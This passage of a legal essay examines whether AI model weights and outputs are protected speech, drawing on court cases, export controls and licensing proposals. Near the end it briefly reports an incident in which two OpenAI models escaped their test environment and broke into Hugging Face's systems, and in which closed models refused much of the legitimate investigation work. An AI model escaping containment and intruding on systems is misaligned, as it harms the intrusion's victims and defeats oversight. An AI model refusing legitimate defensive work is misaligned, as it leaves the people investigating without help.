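The researchers discovered the Texas step in the model, much as a biologist discovers what a gene does, and nobody at Anthropic put it there to inform a reader. Interpretability therefore supports the argument that weights deserve the protection of scientific data more than the argument that they are someone's expression.

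A publisher of weights who needed evidence like that in *Corley* could now call witnesses who study weights professionally. Their testimony would most help a researcher who releases a small, sparse model so that colleagues can inspect it, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. It would do much less for a company that releases a chatbot with hundreds of billions of weights to people who only want to use it.

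### Outputs and the people who read them

A publisher of weights could concede all of this and base a First Amendment claim on the model's outputs instead. If people have a right to read what a model writes, a ban on distributing its weights may infringe that right. The exception for users that Rozenshtein made in April suggested this argument.

Salib argues that outputs are not protected speech, because no one with First Amendment rights communicates through them. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing, so the engineers are not communicating through that description. Training a model does not make its outputs the developer's speech, just as teaching a child to be kind does not make the child's words the parent's. The user is not the speaker either, because the user asks a question to learn something they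 do not know. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company has only the rights of the people who make it up.

Salib accepts that Americans have an interest in reading or hearing speakers who lack rights of their own, but he thinks the First Amendment protects that interest only weakly. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court recognised their interest but ruled against them, requiring the government to give little more than a legitimate reason for excluding him.

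Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, defends the opposite conclusion in *AI + 1A* (2026). He relies on a long line of decisions about the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because a seller liable for the contents of every book would stock fewer, leaving the public less to read. Barthold adds that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails. He thinks human choice at any stage is enough, provided the end product is expressive.

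*Lamont* is a problem for Salib because the propaganda came from a foreign source and the readers still won. *Mandel* concerned immigration, where courts defer to the government, and Barthold calls it "a wash". Salib replies that the Court protected a foreign communist in an earlier immigration case, *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), because he was already in the United States and had speech rights of his own. Neither precedent quite fits a chatbot. People wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, so the Court had no reason to ask whether readers have the same right to receive text that no person wrote. Atkinson and colleagues say readers have no such right, because there is no speech to receive unless a human means something by it.

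An early ruling on the question came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, took his own life. The company moved to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway held that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why the analogies applied, and she found Barrett's doubts in *Moody* instructive.

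FIRE, a free-speech group, urged higher courts to step in, but the case later settled, according to Barthold. The trial judge had declined to decide the question early, and the order binds no other court. The issue is still being litigated. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims about ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

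The part of *Garcia* that the company won may be the more useful one for a publisher of weights. If other judges follow Conway, a publisher could assert the rights of people who want to download a model, without having to show that the weights express anything. It would still have to persuade the court that the model's output is speech.

If Barthold is right about outputs, a publisher of weights could probably rely on its users' right to receive information. He argues that the state may not defeat that right by blocking the channels that carry the information, and for someone who runs a model at home, the weights are the channel. The government would then have to justify its rule, though not necessarily under strict scrutiny. If Salib is right, courts would review the rule much more leniently, but the publisher would not automatically lose, because he too gives some protection to listening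 and to tools for speech. Only the view of Atkinson and colleagues comes close to ruling out this argument entirely.

In *Securing the Weights*, an April conference presentation, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) try to keep the two questions apart. They conclude that sharing weights is conduct because weights are predominantly functional and not a medium of human communication, and they leave listeners' rights to the debate over outputs. This is essentially Rozenshtein's original position, and it is a reasonable account of the file itself. But it cannot settle a claim by users, because a listener's right does not depend on whether the banned item is itself speech. Listeners would have grounds to challenge a law against selling radios, for example, even though it would restrict only machines.

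## The 2026 ruling on gun files and federal limits on AI models

Rozenshtein wants courts to look at what code does before they decide whether the First Amendment covers it. In *Junger* and *Corley*, the courts considered what the code does only after deciding that it was covered. In February 2026, a federal appeals court moved somewhat closer to his position in a case about files for printing guns.

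### The files and the New Jersey law

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts. The best known is for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down while officials decided whether it needed export approval, and the company sued in 2015. The Fifth Circuit declined in 2016 to block the department's rules during the lawsuit, without deciding whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, according to CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. In 2018 the department settled and agreed to allow publication, which several states then tried to stop.

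New Jersey's attorney general threatened in July 2018 to sue the company for public nuisance and negligence. That November the state made it a crime to give certain digital files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers design files and other code that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part.

The company challenged the law together with the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members want to receive the files. In 2023 a district judge dismissed their complaint because it did not show that the files were expressive. He offered them a chance to add facts, but they declined and appealed.

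### What the Third Circuit held

The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause agreed with earlier appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that courts cannot assume it does. Anyone claiming this protection must show that the rule burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

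The plaintiffs relied on *Junger*, which had compared source code to a musical score. Krause answered that a score has no purely functional use, because playing music is always expressive, and that writing a score does not by itself perform any inexpressive task. Some code, however, only makes a machine work. She added that laws against distributing ransomware are not suspect just because ransomware is written in code. She also used Kerr's examples of robbing a bank and kicking someone in the shins to show that an act is not protected speech merely because it can teach something.

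The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information and that all information is speech. They cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause treated that sentence as a side remark, because the Court had assumed for the sake of argument that the records were a "mere commodity" and had objected to the state's attempt to silence one side's marketing. This reading is fair but slightly ungenerous, because the Court also saw "a strong argument" that the records were speech, which Krause mentions only in a footnote.

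The other case they relied on, *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), concerned a secretly recorded phone call between union negotiators. The Supreme Court held that passing on the recording was speech because its purpose was to tell people what the negotiators had said. Krause concluded from this that the purpose of a distribution matters. She thought code was closer to an aeronautical chart, which the Ninth Circuit once compared to a compass because pilots use it as a technical tool.

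Paradis, who regards model weights as encoded text, could say that publishing them delivers that text, just as the recording delivered the call. But most people who download a model rely on it to do something, much as a pilot relies on a chart.

Krause listed what a court must examine in each case:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
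- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

The ruling partly vindicates Rozenshtein, because one circuit now considers function when deciding whether the First Amendment covers code. But Krause's test for coverage is easier to meet than his. He would deny coverage when function outweighs expression, whereas she firmly excluded only code with no expressive use or aim. She did not say how a court should treat code with only a little expressive use and aim, a description that fits many model releases.

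She also did not decide whether gun files are speech. The complaint listed file formats without explaining which files could program a printer or what they conveyed, and some of the listed files, such as plain-text notes about federal gun laws, were plainly outside the New Jersey statute. It asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value but gave no supporting facts, so the court could not apply its own factors. The opinion did not discuss AI models either, so it offers a method for analyzing a case about weights but does not settle how such a case should be decided.

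### One weights file, released twice

No court has yet applied the Third Circuit's factors to model weights, so the application below is the author's own. Suppose a company and a university lab each publish the same file of several billion weights. The company wants customers to run the model, while the lab wants other researchers to check the findings in its paper on how the model stores facts.

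| Factor | Company's release | Lab's release |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers that nobody can read unaided | The same numbers |
| Use in context | Customers run the model to answer questions or build products | Researchers analyse the weights and alter some of them to see what changes |
| Who communicates with whom | The company supplies numbers to its customers' computers | One group of researchers shares evidence with others |
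| Purpose | To perform tasks | To support and test a scientific claim |
| What it communicates | Little that customers would take as a message from the company | The data behind the paper's findings |

The technical nature of the file is the only factor that is the same for the company and the lab, and it counts against both. The company would probably lose on the other factors unless it relied on its customers' right to receive the model's answers. The lab has a respectable claim because it can describe specific people who will learn specific things from the file.

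New Jersey's lawyers could reply that studying weights is like taking apart the padlock in Kerr's analogy, and Krause accepted Kerr's reasoning. The lab would have to argue that its file is part of a scientific exchange, like a dataset attached to an article. I think that argument should succeed for the lab's paper and code, and might succeed for the weights.

Even then, the lab might not win a right to post the file for everyone, because anyone who downloads it can run the model, whatever the lab intended. Krause asked about the particular use that a rule burdens, so a rule that let researchers share weights with each other under controlled access would leave most of the lab's expressive use unrestricted. The company could gain little by attaching a research paper to a commercial release, because a court would still ask how people actually use the file.

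### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores, raise two questions. The first is about venue, since the New Jersey courts refused to send the lawsuit back to Texas, where the Fifth Circuit had said it belonged. The second is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code that passes a further test like Krause's.

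They argue that the Third Circuit openly broke with the Sixth over when a court should consider what code does. They add that the Second and D.C. Circuits side with *Junger*, and that a federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors within two weeks and denied a publisher temporary relief.

The two circuits conflict over method, since Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison by name, but it is less clear that they would decide this case differently. *Junger* was about source code that a professor had written for teaching, and Krause noted that design files may not fit the usual division between source code and object code. The phrase "communicative computer code" also assumes what she found missing from the complaint. In the D.C. Circuit case, as Blackman and Flores acknowledge, the government had conceded First Amendment coverage.

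One of their factual arguments would apply easily to model weights. They stress that gun files do not run by themselves, since a person needs other software, equipment and judgement to make anything with them, and the complaint calls the files "mere information stores". Weights also do nothing until another program reads them. If the Supreme Court accepted that description as enough for First Amendment coverage, publishers of weights would have an obvious precedent.

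New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. According to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court asked for a response on 24 September, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. The Court rarely takes a case without asking for a response, so the request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but most petitions that receive such a request still fail. By 2 December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

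### The export rule that exempted published weights

While the courts were considering the gun-file cases, the federal government was trying to regulate models directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time required export licences for the weights of some models, namely closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The rule exempted published weights. The department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and export rules had long excluded most published technology and software.

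*The Open Weight Paradox* likens this to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". The complaint has some force as a point about security policy. But the exemption also helped the Commerce Department avoid the constitutional question, because a company that keeps its weights secret is not trying to communicate them to the public. In May 2025, two days before developers had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, so no court reviewed it.

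### The order against Anthropic's hosted models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two hosted models, Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable. EFF describes the controls as a ban on any foreign national using them. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. EFF wrongly attributes the controls to an executive order. The June executive order set up a voluntary programme in which companies give the government early access to new models.

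Under the order, Anthropic's customers could no longer put questions to its models and read the answers. The order had little to do with a right to distribute weights, since Anthropic was not trying to publish any and its customers had never received them. Someone could therefore accept all of Rozenshtein's argument about weights and still think the order raised a First Amendment problem.

It also weakens his point that most users rely on hosted models, which supports his argument only while the government doesn't restrict those models. He had already recognised, in a June 2024 Lawfare article with Salib and Bloomfield, that regulating AI output could burden tools for expression too heavily.

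A challenge by users would still have been difficult. Foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020. Americans and foreign residents do, but the government would have argued that they lost access only as a side effect and could use other companies' models for the 19 days. Barthold would answer that the public's right to receive information does not depend on where the information comes from. The claim would then have depended on whether a model's output is speech, which the judge in the Character.AI case declined to decide.

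### The dispute of July 2026

In July the argument moved to open models, after Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came close to the best American ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more advanced ones. He predicted that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism." *Open Models, Closed Minds* (International Center for Law & Economics, Truth on the Market, 2026), which quotes Ball, replies that prices for models slightly behind the frontier are falling as they do in any market when products become alike. It argues that the government should abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims, and adds that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to detect abuse.

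An open letter defending open weights came out a day later, and both Microsoft and Nvidia posted it on their websites. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. The comparison is about economic benefit and does not establish a right to distribute weights, because Congress can restrict useful things.

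A court reviewing a ban on open weights under intermediate scrutiny would want to know whether the ban reduces a real danger, so the more practical arguments would matter. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. If foreign developers publish comparable weights, a ban on American releases may achieve little. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models work only at the right chokepoints.

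Critics say open models lack the safeguards of closed ones, and Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* accepts this as fair. But it also describes a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The closed models Hugging Face first tried using to investigate refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. A total ban on open models would also take them away from people defending against cyberattacks, and a court could count that against the ban.

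### EFF's case that code is still speech

EFF, which backed Bernstein in the 1990s, argues that limits on AI models raise the same concerns as limits on encryption because software conveys ideas and know-how as well as performing tasks. Its argument leaves out the withdrawal of the *Bernstein* opinion and the Third Circuit's new ruling.

EFF is more persuasive when it argues that free expression requires access to tools. This argument concerns a model's users and fits the June order better than a slogan about code. EFF also objects that the government singled out one company without clear standards while other developers faced only voluntary testing. EFF plays down the danger, calling the discovery of software flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model, but R Street, which also opposes tight limits, reports that Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox. A judge would probably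 accept that the security interest was genuine and ask whether the order was a sensible way to serve it.

The government may not punish a company for its public stance, so the export controls could violate the First Amendment if someone proved they were retaliation against Anthropic, even if weights and outputs were not speech. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans, and the government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A court temporarily blocked those sanctions. EFF regards them as unconstitutional retaliation and suspects that the export controls may have had the same motive.

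### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and says that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Supreme Court's decisions have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

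Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more confident. They propose that developers get government approval before training or releasing dangerous models, as aircraft makers and drug companies do before selling their products. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which is almost the reverse of Paradis's view. Even if it does protect weights, they expect licensing with adequate procedures to survive as an "administrative prior restraint".

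Their legal history needs care, because they write that the Ninth Circuit held object code to be unprotected in *Bernstein*, when the court expressed no view on it. The institute that supervised the project calls the work "a starting point" (Mark 2025, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*). The general approach is still sound, since the Supreme Court has long judged licensing schemes by their procedures.

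The four most important safeguards are clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. A clear standard might be a published test of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon, with a score above which officials may refuse a licence. A standard like "inconsistent with national security", the kind in Bernstein's case, lets officials refuse almost anyone. The current federal programme does badly on clarity. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and points out that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders cannot even tell which models it covers.

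Quick review is harder to arrange because thorough testing takes time. A model can lose much of its value in a few months, so a long delay can amount to a ban. Mark and Scher themselves worry that agencies may move too slowly for AI. A fixed deadline would help, although officials would need the power to hold back the weights until it expired.

Export controls are poorly suited to providing the other two safeguards. The 2018 export-control law exempts most decisions from the usual form of judicial review, leaving a company to bring a constitutional claim if it can. A better statute would require officials who want to block a release to go to a judge promptly and prove the danger, with secret test results filed under seal if necessary. Mark and Scher expect that a licensing system would require new legislation in any case.

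Some rules would fail even with good procedures. Mark and Scher also consider classifying AI research, as the government classifies nuclear secrets, and concede that this would be a classic prior restraint. To justify it, the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. A licensing system limited to weights would be much easier to defend than one that also barred researchers from publishing the papers and readable code behind them.
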